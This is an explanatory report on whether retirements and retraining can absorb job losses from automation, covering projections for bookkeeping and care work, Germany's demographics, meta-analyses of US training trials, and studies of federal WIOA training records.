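| Occupation | Jobs in 2025 | Projected change by 2035 | Average yearly cut as a share of the workforce | Would retirements of 2.5% a year cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1,532,400 | −85,600 | 0.6% | Yes |
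| Bank tellers | 339,200 | −44,700 | 1.4% | Yes |
| Data entry keyers | 131,800 | −33,600 | 2.9% | No |
| Word processors and typists | 40,400 | −13,900 | 4.2% | No |

Some data entry keyers and typists will have to find other work before they retire, unless they are much older than the example assumes.

Even for bookkeepers, retirements can absorb the job cuts only if employers cut the posts that retirees leave. The wholesaler that installed invoice software had no reason to wait until its clerk turned 65. The pace of the cuts also matters, because 8,560 posts a year is a ten-year average. If employers made the whole cut in two years, they would remove about 42,800 posts a year, more than the 37,000 annual retirements could cover.

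The displaced clerk may still find her next job at another firm where someone has retired. With 144,100 openings a year, another bookkeeping post could well be easier to get than a job in a new field. When employers shrink an occupation by not replacing retirees, people trying to enter it lose out, including anyone who has just retrained for it.

### What the growing occupations offer a clerk

If the clerk follows the largest projected growth, she will end up in care work. Home health and personal care aides had a median pay of $34,900 in May 2024, according to BLS. The median for bookkeeping clerks was $50,670 a year later. The clerk used to earn $48,000, so the aides' median would be a 27% pay cut, and experience might not make up the difference. Arizona State University's *Personal Care Aides* puts the 90th percentile of pay at $46,122, so nine in ten of these aides earn less than she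 did.

Aide jobs are comparatively easy to enter. They typically require a high school diploma, and some employers don't ask for one, though certified home health and hospice agencies may require formal training or a test. A course can help a displaced clerk pass that test but won't raise the job's pay.

Older people live in every town, so a clerk in a small town with few other office employers might find care work without moving. She would have to travel to her clients, whereas most bookkeeping clerks work full time in an office. In 2025, BLS found that fewer than one in 200 personal care aides could routinely work from home, about two-thirds had schedules that varied, and 60% could not pause for a short unscheduled break.

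For 2024–34, BLS projected about 765,800 openings a year for home health and personal care aides, roughly nine times the yearly growth in the latest projections. Most of the openings therefore arise because aides leave, many of them probably because of low pay and irregular hours. A displaced worker who takes one of these jobs may soon leave too.

Better-paid jobs in health care exist, but they are fewer and harder to enter. Physical therapist assistants earned a median of $65,510 in 2024 and occupational therapy assistants $68,340. Both occupations typically require a two-year associate's degree, and states also require a licence or similar credential. Either job would count as redeployment for the clerk if she stayed in it. But in its 2024–34 projections, BLS expected the two occupations together to add only about 34,000 jobs, well under half the number that bookkeeping is projected to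 lose. Nurse practitioners, the fastest-growing occupation in the new projections, need a master's degree. Projections don't measure how often trainees change occupation, so that evidence has to come from the records of federal training programmes.

### Germany's larger wave of retirements

Germany's baby boom peaked in 1964, with about 1.36 million births, and the birth rate then fell much further than the American one. The 1964 cohort reaches the pension age of 67 in 2031, the same year the 2011 cohort, about 660,000 births, turns 20. Migration has changed the size of both cohorts since, but the imbalance remains large. Germany's Federal Statistical Office calculated in 2022 that 12.9 million economically active people, almost 30% of the 2021 labour force, would pass 67 by 2036.

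The most widely quoted projection for Germany comes from the Institute for Employment Research (IAB), the research arm of the Federal Employment Agency. *Projektion des Erwerbspersonenpotenzials bis 2060* (Fuchs, Söhnlein and Weber, 2021) covers Germany's potential labour force, which includes the employed, the unemployed and people who would work under better conditions. With no migration and no change in the share of people working at each age, it would shrink by 7.2 million between 2020 and 2035. With rising participation and net immigration of 400,000 a year, it would stay roughly constant until 2060. The 7.2 million is better read as the size of the gap that migration and longer working lives would have to fill than as a forecast, which is how news reports often present it.

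The Federal Employment Agency also publishes an annual list of shortage occupations, based on indicators such as how long vacancies stay open and the number of jobseekers per vacancy. It listed 200 occupations for 2022 and 163 for 2024, with nursing and the building trades prominent in both years. Retirements did not slow between those years, so the shorter list presumably reflects a weak economy. Unemployment passed three million in August 2025.

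A displaced office worker in Germany would find many of the listed occupations hard to enter. Qualifying as a nurse takes three years of full-time training, and skilled trades usually require a recognised vocational certificate that takes about as long. A 58-year-old who retrained would have only a few working years left to earn back the cost.

### Why ageing brings more automation

The economists Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) argue in *Demographics and Automation* that population ageing causes some automation. Factories rely on young and middle-aged workers for most manual production work. As a population ages, these workers become scarcer relative to older ones and their labour becomes more expensive, so it pays firms to buy machines that do the same tasks.

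Acemoglu and Restrepo compared countries from the early 1990s to the mid-2010s and found that ageing alone accounted for about 35% of the variation in the adoption of industrial robots. Fast-ageing Germany, Japan and South Korea installed far more robots per worker than the United States did. The effect was larger in industries that depended most on middle-aged workers and whose tasks robots could do. Because some other factor might have caused both the ageing and the robot adoption, they also predicted each country's ageing from its birth rates decades earlier, which the later robots cannot have influenced. This predicted ageing was also linked to robot adoption.

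A firm whose machinists are retiring may therefore buy a robot instead of hiring, in which case the retirements create no openings. Estimating the need for retraining by adding the jobs retirees will leave to the jobs automation will remove counts some jobs twice. The finding concerns factory robots, though, and applies less well to care, where the shortage may be just as severe but machines can do much less of the work.

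*The firm side of labour shortages* (Filippucci, Laengle and Marcolin, 2025) analysed a survey of employers in 36 countries and found that highly productive firms short of particular skills respond by automating, reorganising and training.

Automation can also ease the shortages that ageing creates. Dorville, Filippucci and Marcolin (2025), in *How do structural trends affect labour shortages and mismatch?*, studied labour market tightness, usually defined as vacancies per unemployed person, in 34 sectors across 26 OECD countries. The spread of digital technology and the shift away from fossil fuels increased tightness, while ageing did so only over time. Import competition and the spread of AI that substitutes for labour reduced it. The analysis covers 2010–19, before generative AI, according to the OECD's *From symptoms to solutions*. That summary of the work concludes that rising demand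 for labour contributed more to shortages than shrinking supply did.

The demographic pressure will grow slowly. The foresight service Shaping Tomorrow cites an OECD projection from November 2025 that the working-age population of member countries will fall by an average of 13% by 2064, or roughly a third of a percent a year. Some of the steepest declines are projected for Italy, South Korea and Poland.

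### Whether there is a general shortage of workers

An employer may be unable to fill a post because the pay or working conditions are poor. In the OECD summary, about 40% of transport firms with shortages name long or unsocial hours as a key reason. Causa, Soldani and colleagues (2025), in *Labour shortages and labour market inequalities*, found more shift work and greater risks to physical and mental health in the sectors and occupations with larger shortages. Filippucci and colleagues attribute shortages at low-productivity firms to lower wages and poorer working conditions. Retraining displaced workers would do little to improve the pay or conditions of these jobs.

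Real pay grew surprisingly slowly in most OECD countries during the labour shortages after the pandemic, and the OECD's *From resilience to risk* (2026) reports that in a third of them it is still below its level of early 2021. The OECD suggests that firms hesitate to grant rises they cannot reverse, and that paying newcomers more causes resentment among existing staff. Wages did rise faster than average where shortages in low-paid work were most acute, partly because minimum wages went up. Pay can evidently adjust in at least some markets, but in health and long-term care it depends heavily on how much governments are willing to spend.

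Higher wages mostly move workers from one employer to another, so a shrinking population would still leave some jobs empty unless more people worked. Labour force participation among 55- to 64-year-olds in OECD countries has risen by nearly 18 percentage points since its low in 1994. The OECD calculates that many countries could more than offset ageing's effect on the employed share of their population over the coming decades if they matched the employment rates of the best-performing countries. This is optimistic because it assumes that people with bad backs or sick parents can work as long as people elsewhere do.

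Migration can rise or fall faster than wages or retirement habits change. OECD countries admitted a record 6.5 million permanent immigrants in 2023, not counting Ukrainian refugees, while Axios describes a huge drop in immigration to the United States over the past year or so. The OECD doubts that migration alone can fully offset ageing, but over the next decade a government's visa decisions may affect the number of unfilled jobs more than its spending on training does.

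Retraining can still help, because one occupation can be short of workers while another has too many applicants. Marois and Potančoková point out in *Firms short of talent, workers short of opportunity* that European employers in health care and IT report staff shortages while overqualified graduates are underemployed or out of work. The OECD compared the number of vacancies in each sector with the number of unemployed people who had last worked there. In 2010 most sectors had more jobseekers than vacancies. By 2022 nearly every sector would have needed people from other sectors to fill its vacancies, compared with about half of sectors in 2019.

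That is the best evidence here that employers need workers to change fields, but 2022 was close to the peak of the post-pandemic boom, and labour markets have eased since. Many firms also prefer to train their existing staff. More than a third of firms with severe recruitment difficulties in 2022–23 did so, which helps those workers keep up but doesn't directly help people laid off by other employers.

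## What randomised trials of US job training found on average

The offer of a place on a US training programme slightly raises a jobseeker's earnings and chance of having a job later. In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, published a review of 56 randomised studies of such programmes. According to its announcement, the average offer raised earnings by about $1,000 a year and employment by two to three percentage points, while a place cost about $13,000.

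David Roodman, an independent researcher, and Maxim Massenkoff, an economist at Anthropic, wrote the review, *An Evidence Review of Worker Retraining*. Good news about retraining would suit their publisher, since its products might cause some of the job losses that retraining is meant to remedy. But Roodman and Massenkoff concluded that existing programmes would probably fall short if AI displaced workers on a large scale.

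### Which programmes and trainees the average describes

The review covers stand-alone training programmes. Fain (2026) reports in *No-Regrets Bets*, written for the newsroom Work Shift, that the review leaves out apprenticeships, community colleges and vocational tracks in high schools. The trainees were mostly young, low-income jobseekers preparing to become nursing aides, IT support technicians or welders, and the courses took six months on average.

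These limits exclude much of the training a displaced worker might take. Holzer (2025), in *Workforce Development in the US*, lists three main kinds: college courses, other publicly funded or private programmes, and on-the-job training, including apprenticeships. Most of the 56 studies cover the second kind. The average would not cover the bookkeeping clerk's technician course if she took it at a community college.

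Roodman and Massenkoff combined the studies in a meta-analysis, which helps because most single trials are too small to detect an effect of two points. A meta-analysis usually takes a weighted average, weighting each study by one divided by the square of its standard error, so that more precise studies count for more. If one trial finds a gain of 4 points with a standard error of 2, and another finds 1 point with a standard error of 1, the second gets four times the weight. The pooled estimate is then 1.6 points, compared with a simple average of 2.5. Most meta-analyses also allow for real differences between programmes, which makes the weights more equal.

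Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's models, extracted the characteristics and results of each study. Random mistakes would mostly add noise, but a systematic mistake, such as taking the most prominent result from every study, could make the average too high.

Work Shift gives the average effects as about 2 percentage points for employment and $800 a year for earnings, slightly below the figures in the announcement. The difference probably comes from when the studies measured the effects. The Stochastic Parrot's *The Programs That Work Screen Out Four in Five Applicants* (2026), an AI-written article about the review, puts the employment effect at 2.8 points in the second year and 1.7 points in the third to fifth years. If those figures are right, more than a third of the employment gain fades within a few years, the announcement's range includes the early effect, and Work Shift's figure is closer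 to the later one.

The average also combines very different programmes. An evaluation of Job Corps, a large federal programme for young people, found essentially no effect, while a few sector programmes raised pay by $5,000 to $10,000 a year.

### What $13,000 buys

If a city offers 100 places at $13,000 each, it spends $1.3 million, and two or three more people have jobs than would have otherwise. The table shows the cost per additional person in work and how long the higher earnings would have to last to equal the cost of a place. The last row discounts future earnings by 3% a year, because money received later is worth less than money today.

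| | Using Anthropic's figures | Using Work Shift's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on employment | 2 to 3 points | 2 points |
| Effect on yearly earnings | $1,000 | $800 |
| Cost per additional person in work | $433,000 to $650,000 | $650,000 |
| Years of higher earnings needed to equal the cost | 13 | 16 |
| The same, discounted at 3% a year | 17 | 23 |

The cost per additional person employed makes training look more expensive than it is, because that person may work for several years. If a gain of 2.5 percentage points in employment lasted five years, each training place would add an eighth of a year of work, at a cost of about $104,000 per additional year.

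The cost per offer may also be lower than $13,000. Work Shift describes that figure as the cost per participant, but the announcement compares it with the effect of an offer. If a quarter of the people offered a place never enrolled and cost nothing, the average offer would cost $9,750, and a gain of $1,000 a year would cover that in about ten years, before discounting.

Roodman and Massenkoff estimate that the programmes roughly break even, counting gains to both the trainee and the government. The Stochastic Parrot puts the average trainee's additional lifetime earnings, after discounting, at $14,146 for programmes that consist mainly of training. Part of that goes to the government through higher taxes and lower benefit payments, which return more than half of what it spent. If the government spends $13,000 and gets back $7,000, its net cost is $6,000 and the trainee keeps a little over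 $7,100. The $7,000 comes out of the trainee's gain, so it is not an additional benefit to society.

This result depends on the gains lasting a long time. At a 3% discount rate, $1,000 a year would have to continue for about 19 years to be worth $14,146. Few trials follow people for nearly that long, and the employment effect appears to fade, which is a reason to doubt that the gains last. Older trainees also have less time to benefit. A 58-year-old who earned an additional $1,000 every year until 67 would gain about $7,800 after discounting, less than the $13,000 cost.

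### The largest federal experiment

From 2011 to 2013, the research firm Mathematica ran an experiment for the US Department of Labor with roughly 35,000 jobseekers in 28 local areas. It tested the Adult and Dislocated Worker programmes under the Workforce Investment Act of 1998 (WIA), which the current federal training law replaced. "Dislocated worker" is the law's term for a displaced worker, so many people in the trial had a real work history.

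Mathematica randomly assigned the jobseekers to three levels of help. The first group could use only "core" services, such as job listings, self-service search tools and brief help from staff. The second group could also use "intensive" services, meaning skills assessments and one-to-one career counselling. The third group, by far the largest, could use all of these services and also apply for money for a training course.

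Comparing the second and third groups isolates the effect of offering training money. Mathematica found no evidence that this offer raised employment or earnings over the 30 months after assignment. People with access to intensive services, which included counselling, earned more than those limited to core services. The New Jersey experiment had produced the same pattern.

Despite this result, the courses may still have helped the people who took them. Many people in the full-access group never took a course, and many in the counselling group trained with other funding, so the share who trained differed much less between the groups than their labels suggest. If the offer raised that share by 10 percentage points, a course that added $1,000 a year to each extra trainee's earnings would raise the group's average by only $100, which even a trial of this size could easily miss. Thirty months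 is also short, because a trainee may spend the first year in class and earn less than she otherwise would.

The lack of an effect is still useful information for a government deciding what to fund next. Some of the money paid for training that people would have arranged anyway, and the cheaper service had the clearer benefit.

### Pooled evidence from other countries

Busso, Cristia and colleagues (2022) found a similar average for a different set of programmes in *The Effectiveness of Adult Retraining*, a review for the Inter-American Development Bank. They pooled evaluations of 40 programmes for unemployed people in Latin America, Europe, the United States and elsewhere. To approximate workers who had recently lost jobs, they left out programmes aimed only at people under 25, along with wage subsidies and programmes that only helped with job search. They accepted several methods besides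 randomised trials.

Participants' chances of having a job rose by 2.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 4 points. Their wages rose by 0.08 of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely wages are spread. If the standard deviation of yearly pay is $20,000, for example, that is a rise of $1,600. The employment gain is almost the same as the American one, but it is for people who took part, and the average across everyone offered a place would be smaller.

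Busso and colleagues attribute 82% of the variation in the employment estimates, and 98% in the wage estimates, to real differences between programmes rather than chance. The employment estimates ranged from a fall of 17 percentage points to a rise of 21, although both extremes came from studies too imprecise to rule out zero effect.

Some of these differences concern choices a government could make. Courses run by private institutions raised employment, while those designed and run by public agencies had no effect on average. The few programmes that taught only soft skills, such as communication and time management, did not work. Courses of up to 480 hours raised employment by 3 percentage points, but the effect of longer ones was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Busso and colleagues warn against reading too much into any one comparison, because courses that differed in one feature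 often differed in others. For instance, many of the short courses took place only in a classroom, while most of the long ones included an internship.

The difference in programme size is more worrying. Programmes run by charities and international organisations raised employment more than government programmes did, but they trained an average of 339 people each, compared with 2,545 for government programmes. A government that copied a successful small course for tens of thousands of displaced workers might not get the same result.

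The programmes in the sample also served people less like displaced workers than the review's purpose implies. Only four specifically targeted people past their youth. The others included a nine-day soft-skills course for women in Jordan and the Dominican Republic's "Youth and Employment" programme.

Other reviews have found similar results. What Works Growth's *Employment training* (2016), a British evidence review, found that adult training can have a positive but modest effect on earnings and employment. *What Works for Active Labor Market Policies?*, by the economists Levy Yeyati, Montané and Sartorio, reviewed 102 randomised trials from around the world, covering wage subsidies, job-search help and support for self-employment as well as training. About a third of the 652 estimated effects were positive and statistically significant. Good results were more common where the economy was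 growing and unemployment was low.

Tax records now offer a way to study variation in programme effects that the trials cannot measure. In *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026) used the records of all American adults from 1999 to 2025 to predict what each trainee would have earned without a programme. They checked the method against 37 randomised trials and found that its typical error was about as large as the trials' own. They then applied it to places and years without a trial and found that the effect of a single programme varied substantially between places and over time. Chetty also leads an organisation that uses these methods to invest in training programmes, so he has an interest in their success. If the finding holds up, a national average and an old trial of the same course in another city are both poor guides to the effect of any one course.

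### Whether the results apply to experienced workers

Young jobseekers with little work history mostly need a first steady job, while experienced displaced workers can often find work, but at lower pay than before. The Chicago Fed's *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?* attributes most of displaced workers' losses to this lower pay, and the Pennsylvania records led to the same conclusion.

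The average effects suggest that the programmes mainly help people find work. If an offer of training puts 2.5 more people in every 100 into work, and each earns $30,000, those jobs add $750 to the group's average earnings. That leaves only about $250 of the $1,000 gain to come from better pay among people who would have worked anyway. The $30,000 is an assumption, and a lower wage would leave more room for pay rises, but the programmes probably did little for the pay of people who already had good prospects of finding a job.

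The gain is also small compared with what a displaced worker can lose. A clerk whose $48,000 salary falls by a quarter loses $12,000 a year, so an extra $1,000 would replace a twelfth of her loss. She also gives up more pay while she studies. If she could earn $31,000 a year at a call centre, six months of full-time study would cost her $15,500, while a teenager without a job offer might give up almost nothing. Roodman and Massenkoff caution that even the successful sector programmes were not built with skilled professionals in mind, and that such people might have to study for several years to get back to their former pay.

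Experienced workers could also gain more than the trial participants did, because they have references and work habits that employers value and may choose courses with a clearer idea of the job they want. Leung and Pei (2023) argue that evaluations of training programmes cover only a narrow part of how unemployed Americans learn new skills. They used Ohio records to study unemployed people who enrolled in colleges and other post-secondary institutions. Those who enrolled had lower earnings for two years, but three to four years after starting they earned about 6% more than similar people who had not enrolled, which is $2,400 a year for someone on $40,000.

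Most of the gain came from people who changed industry, particularly those who moved into health care. Filling the openings left by retiring workers would require this kind of move. But Leung and Pei matched people from records instead of assigning them at random, so part of the 6% gain may reflect the ambition of those who enrolled. There is less randomised evidence on displaced workers, and it is less encouraging. It includes the New Jersey and WIA experiments, neither of which found a clear gain from adding retraining to less intensive help.

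### Crowding out

An ordinary trial can't show whether a trainee took a job from someone else. Suppose 1,000 people are offered training and 25 more of them find work than in the control group. At $13,000 a place, each additional job costs $520,000. If 10 of those 25 jobs would otherwise have gone to people outside the trial, total employment rises by only 15, and each additional job costs about $867,000.

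In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2013), Bruno Crépon and co-authors measured this in France with a two-stage experiment. The programme gave intensive job-placement help to young graduates who had been unemployed for at least six months. The researchers first randomly chose what share of eligible jobseekers in each of 235 local job-centre areas would get an offer: none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all. They then randomly chose which jobseekers in each area would get one.

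The second draw lets researchers compare people with and without an offer in the same area, as in a normal trial. The first draw also lets them compare people without an offer in areas where the programme operated with similar jobseekers in areas where nobody received an offer. If the programme harmed no one, these two groups should do equally well.

After eight months, graduates who were offered the programme were more likely to have a stable job than graduates in the same areas who were not. But those without an offer did worse than they would have in an area without the programme, so part of the apparent gain came at their expense. This harm was greater where jobs were scarce. The advantage of an offer also faded within months, and Crépon and colleagues concluded that the programme had brought very little net benefit.

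The French programme taught people how to search for jobs rather than a new occupation. Job-search help mainly changes who reaches a vacancy first, whereas training can enable someone to do work that no other applicant could. Training may therefore crowd out fewer other job seekers, particularly in the long run, when employers can expand because they have found the skills they need. Few training trials randomise whole areas as the French experiment did, so the size of this difference is unknown.

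Crowding out probably matters more when many people lose jobs at once, because vacancies are scarcer and the people competing for them often come from the same occupations and take the same courses. If 500 clerks in a city retrain as network technicians in the same year, they will mostly compete with each other, whereas one clerk retraining alone would barely affect anyone else's chances.

Even if trainees took no jobs from other workers, the average programme would do little about high unemployment. The American labour force, employed and unemployed together, numbers about 170 million, so a one-point rise in the unemployment rate means roughly 1.7 million more people without jobs. The average programme puts 2.5 more people in work for every 100 places offered, so a government would need to offer 68 million places to offset that rise, at a cost of nearly $900 billion. A smaller programme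 could still help if it trained people for posts that employers cannot fill. A displaced clerk who qualifies as a physical therapist assistant in a town with unfilled posts takes nobody's job, and other clerks face one fewer competitor for bookkeeping vacancies.

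## Federal training under the US Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act

Displaced American workers who want federal funding for a course usually apply under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014 (WIOA). The law funds job-search help for millions of people and training for a small minority of them. The large federal experiment tested the law that WIOA replaced, so most of the evidence on the current system comes from records that states send to the US Department of Labor. Two research teams have analysed those records. One concluded that the system rarely moves people out of routine work, and the other that training raises the pay of workers from AI-exposed jobs by thousands of dollars a year. These findings conflict less than they appear to, but neither is a reliable estimate of the training's effect.

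### From the job centre to the course

The displaced bookkeeping clerk would start at an American Job Center, a public office where anyone can search job listings and get help with applications. The law allows her to get training only if a caseworker judges that she is able to complete the course and that job-search help alone is unlikely to get her a job that supports her or pays about what she used to earn. She would apply through the Dislocated Worker stream, which also accepts people who have received notice of a layoff but are still working. A separate Adult stream gives priority to people with low incomes or on public assistance.

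If the caseworker agrees, the clerk gets a voucher (an Individual Training Account) to spend on a course from an approved list. Ohio alone had approved about 7,000 courses, according to Leung and Pei. Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, report that voucher holders choose from more than 75,000 programmes without comparable data on their results. So the clerk may know what two technician courses cost but not which one's students found better jobs. She can usually keep drawing unemployment benefits while she attends an approved course.

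Jacobs and Canedy examined about 23 million completed periods of participation from 2017 to 2023 and found that only 4.5% included training. About four-fifths of the records came from the basic job-search service. Training is more common in the Adult and Dislocated Worker streams, which together serve roughly 500,000 people a year. Their counts imply that about a quarter of Adult participants and 18% of Dislocated Worker participants trained, but they also cite an estimate of 200,000 training vouchers a year, which would put the share across both streams at 40%. Those vouchers cost about $500 million a year, or $2,500 each, less than a fifth of the cost of a training place in the randomised trials.

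The system descends from the Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962. Congress replaced the main training law in 1973, 1982, 1998 and 2014. The 1998 law widened access and introduced the vouchers that let trainees choose their own courses. Today's trainees have little in common with the displaced steelworkers who partly prompted the 1962 law. Their median age is 30, 62.5% have low incomes, and their most common previous jobs are customer service representative and cashier. Jacobs and Canedy describe WIOA as mainly a "second chance" programme that helps vulnerable people back into steady work.

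### How often participants moved to better-paid or less routine work

Jacobs and Canedy wanted to know whether WIOA had made workers less vulnerable to automation. They scored each participant on changes in pay and in routine task intensity, a measure of how far an occupation consists of repetitive tasks that older automation can take over. The score separates routine cognitive work, such as copying figures from invoices into a ledger, from routine manual work, such as repeating one operation on a packing line:

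score = 0.5 × change in pay − 0.25 × change in routine cognitive work − 0.25 × change in routine manual work

Each change ranges from −1 to 1, as does the score. A worker whose pay component rises by 0.2 scores 0.1 if her new job is as routine as her old one. If the new job is 0.4 higher on the scale for routine manual work, the two changes cancel out and she scores zero.

The median score was 0.01 and the average 0.05. About 27% of participants went back to the same occupation and 45% to the same industry. These figures cover all participants, about 95% of whom received no training. Job-search help isn't meant to change anyone's occupation, and for a bookkeeping clerk another bookkeeping job may well be the best result available. Under this score, that result counts as an improvement only if her pay rises.

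Among people with a score, 61% of those who trained scored above zero, slightly more than the 58% of those who didn't. Most of the improvement was in pay, which rose after inflation for about three-quarters of trainees. Only 39% moved to an occupation with less routine cognitive work, and 29% to one with less routine manual work. On average, trainees' new jobs involved slightly more routine manual work than their old ones. The paper's text describes this change as a small improvement, but its formula and reported averages agree only if routine manual work increased. An increase is plausible because 16% of trainees became truck drivers, by far the most common occupation after training.

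Even the pay rises may have had little to do with the courses. Before they entered, trainees had earned about half as much as other participants, and for many this was probably a temporary dip. Jacobs and Canedy checked this with a matched comparison and found trainees scored 0.009 lower than similar people who had not trained. They treat the estimate with caution because they had to match many of the untrained people to several trainees each.

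The larger problem is that many local agencies don't report participants' occupations, so Jacobs and Canedy could compute the score for only 229,966 records, about 1% of the total. Judging by their state figures, Mississippi supplied more than a third of these, though it accounts for 1.5% of all records. They weighted the usable records to resemble the full population in age, race, schooling and several other characteristics, but not in state of residence, so the national results depend heavily on Mississippi, a low-wage state.

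A cruder version of the score uses the participant's industry instead of occupation and covers nearly half the records. In that version, 58% of trainees and 48% of other participants scored above zero. The trainees' advantage is larger than with the occupation-based score, but an industry's average is a poor guide to one person's job, since a hospital, for example, employs both surgeons and filing clerks.

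### Older workers and apprentices

The share of participants scoring above zero fell steadily with age, from 75% among 15- to 19-year-olds to 65% in the early twenties, 56% in the early forties and 47% in the early sixties. This doesn't show that training works less well for older people, because teenagers' pay usually rises quickly whether or not they visit a job centre. The true gap may be wider, because the score leaves out everyone who failed to find work, and older participants were more often unemployed when they entered.

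The results for displaced workers are similarly weak. In the Dislocated Worker stream, 49% scored above zero, compared with 66% in the Adult stream. A worker who lost a $48,000 salary has much more to recover than one who earned $12,000.

Employer-led training had some of the best results. An apprentice learns an occupation in a paid job, usually with some classes, while customised training prepares people for a particular employer. The table shows the main types of training. The figures in its last column are approximate because each is the number of participants multiplied by the share with a score.

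| Type of training | Share scoring above zero | Average change in pay component | Records with a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 58% | 0.10 | 150,000 |
| Occupational skills course | 59% | 0.16 | 46,000 |
| On-the-job training | 61% | 0.16 | 15,000 |
| Customised training | 71% | 0.17 | 2,400 |
| Registered apprenticeship | 71% | 0.10 | 1,900 |
| Job-readiness training | 73% | 0.31 | 60 |

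Job-readiness training, which covers skills such as interviewing and punctuality, has the highest figures, but they are based on only about 60 people. An unusually large share of apprentices ended up better off, yet their average pay gain was no larger than that of people who had no training. Apprentices are young, with an average age of 28, and are more likely than other participants to have a job when they enter. Jacobs and Canedy adjusted for such differences in a second matched comparison and found that apprentices scored 0.038 higher than similar participants. This is the study's most encouraging result, but it is based on only 1,483 pairs. An employer had also chosen each apprentice, presumably for qualities that aren't in the records.

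Apprenticeships are currently too rare to do much for displaced workers, making up about 2% of WIOA training in 2023–24. Expanding them requires firms that are willing to hire beginners, and those firms may prefer a 22-year-old beginner to a former clerk in her fifties.

### Trainees' pay compared with that of similar jobseekers

Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, used the same federal records to estimate what training adds to pay. They paired each trainee with someone who had received only job-search help, had left the system in the same year, and had worked in the same broad group of occupations at a similar level of AI exposure. Among the people who met those conditions, they chose the person closest in age, sex, schooling, location and other characteristics. They then compared the pair's earnings in the three quarters after they left.

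The first version, published in August 2025, covered 108,215 trainees from 2012 to 2023. Trainees whose old occupations had above-median AI exposure earned about 14% more than the people they were matched with, or about $1,470 more a quarter in 2010 dollars. Trainees from less exposed occupations had a larger gain.

The first version also found that trainees who aimed for AI-intensive work gained about $1,040 a quarter, 29% less than the average for trainees from exposed occupations. The label "AI-intensive" is misleading, because it covers any occupation with above-median exposure. In an interview for the Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job — can retraining help?* (2025), the co-author Karen Ni names customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks as the most common highly exposed occupations among the trainees. The result is therefore a reason for a bookkeeper to be wary of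 training for another clerical job, but it provides little evidence about whether she should learn to use AI.

The revised version of *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* starts from 1.9 million spells of training, extends to 2024 and emphasizes change over time. For workers from highly exposed occupations, the gain from training rose from about $900 a quarter before 2020 to $2,900 in 2022–24. (The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary gives rounder figures of $1,000 and $3,000.) Workers from less exposed occupations had high gains throughout.

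The explanation changed as well. In the first version, Hyman and colleagues noted that the gains came mostly from the latest years, when employers were short of staff. They suggested that a training certificate helps more when firms have to consider people they would normally pass over. In the revision, they attribute the rise mainly to moves into less exposed occupations, and to a lesser extent to more courses in skills that complement AI. The revised summary doesn't repeat the 29% figure, but the new explanation also implies that workers do better by leaving exposed work. Both explanations could be right, since changing occupation is easier when employers are short of staff. If the shortage mattered most, the gains should have shrunk as hiring cooled.

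The revised estimate is too large to accept without strong evidence. A gain of $2,900 a quarter is $11,600 a year, which is more than ten times the average effect of an offer of training in the randomised trials and larger than the gains from the best sector programmes. Some of the difference arises because the trial averages included people who never enrolled. But there was no clear gain in the federal experiment, which used much the same kind of voucher.

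Hyman and colleagues argue that who gets training depends partly on chance, because two similar people may meet different caseworkers. This would make the comparison more reliable if caseworkers decided more or less arbitrarily, but the law requires them to select people who can complete a course, and a caseworker who meets an applicant will notice determination, or the lack of it, that no database records. Trainees were also more likely than their matches to have some work when they entered. However, the two groups had similar earnings before they entered, even though the researchers had not matched them on earnings, and this is some evidence that they were comparable.

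### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Jacobs and Canedy mostly compare people with their own past, whereas Hyman and colleagues compare trainees with other jobseekers. The choice of comparison can reverse a trend. In Jacobs and Canedy's study, the share of participants scoring above zero fell from 65% in 2020 to 48% in 2023, while the gain from training measured by Hyman and colleagues was rising. If a trainee's quarterly pay rose by $500 after inflation while a matched jobseeker's fell by $2,400, Hyman and colleagues would record a gain of $2,900, even in a bad year for jobseekers generally.

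The two studies also define a good move differently. If a bookkeeping clerk becomes a truck driver, Hyman and colleagues would say her exposure to AI has fallen, because AI could largely do her old job but can do much less of her new one. Jacobs and Canedy would count leaving routine cognitive work as an improvement but taking up routine manual work as a drawback. Jacobs and Canedy chose their measure because AI had displaced few people, if any, before 2023, and it suits the past better than the future. Neither measure accounts for the driverless trucks that companies are now developing.

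The samples also differ. Hyman and colleagues included only people with an occupation and some earnings in all six quarters they observed, three before the programme and three after. These people had earned about $40,000 a year, roughly four times as much as the trainees in the 2023 records that Jacobs and Canedy used. Both samples leave out people who finished the programme without finding work, which inflates Jacobs and Canedy's results. The omission may matter less for Hyman and colleagues, who report nearly identical gains when they relax the earnings rule.

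These differences don't fully resolve the conflict. In the matched comparison by Jacobs and Canedy, trainees scored slightly lower than similar people who had not trained. If those trainees had moved towards routine work as much as trainees in general did, the score implies that their pay component was only about 0.01 higher than their matches', compared with 0.07 before matching. Most of the apparent pay advantage would then have come from who enrolled. This is a rough inference from a weak comparison, but it is evidence against a gain of thousands of dollars a year.

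### Unemployed workers who enrol in college

Most unemployed people who study don't go through the federal training programme. Among Ohioans who claimed unemployment insurance between 2004 and 2011, nearly 88,000 enrolled in public colleges and technical centres after a layoff, while 27,000 trained through WIOA's predecessor. Many in the first group would have relied on Pell grants (the main federal grants for students from low- and middle-income families), loans and tax credits.

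The gain of about 6% that Leung and Pei found three to four years after enrolment is $348 a quarter, far below the figures in either version of the WIOA study. It came mostly from more people being in work, and less from higher pay for those already working. The gain grew to 13% for an early group they could follow for ten years. Studies that stop after three quarters may therefore miss some of the benefit of a longer course, though they also miss the two years of low earnings that come first.

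The Ohio estimate is more credible than most matched comparisons. Leung and Pei had at least three years of earnings from before each layoff, enough to tell a temporary dip from a low salary. When they tested the method on data from an older randomised trial of federal training, it came close to the experimental result. The method still can't account for a worker who enrolled because a hospital had promised her a job.

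Gains were larger for people who enrolled during the Great Recession of 2007–09. They finished their courses as hiring recovered. WIOA training also produced the largest gains when employers were short of staff, so in both studies the trainees who gained most were looking for work in an improving market. A recession may be a good time to study because there are fewer jobs to give up, if the recession ends before the course does.

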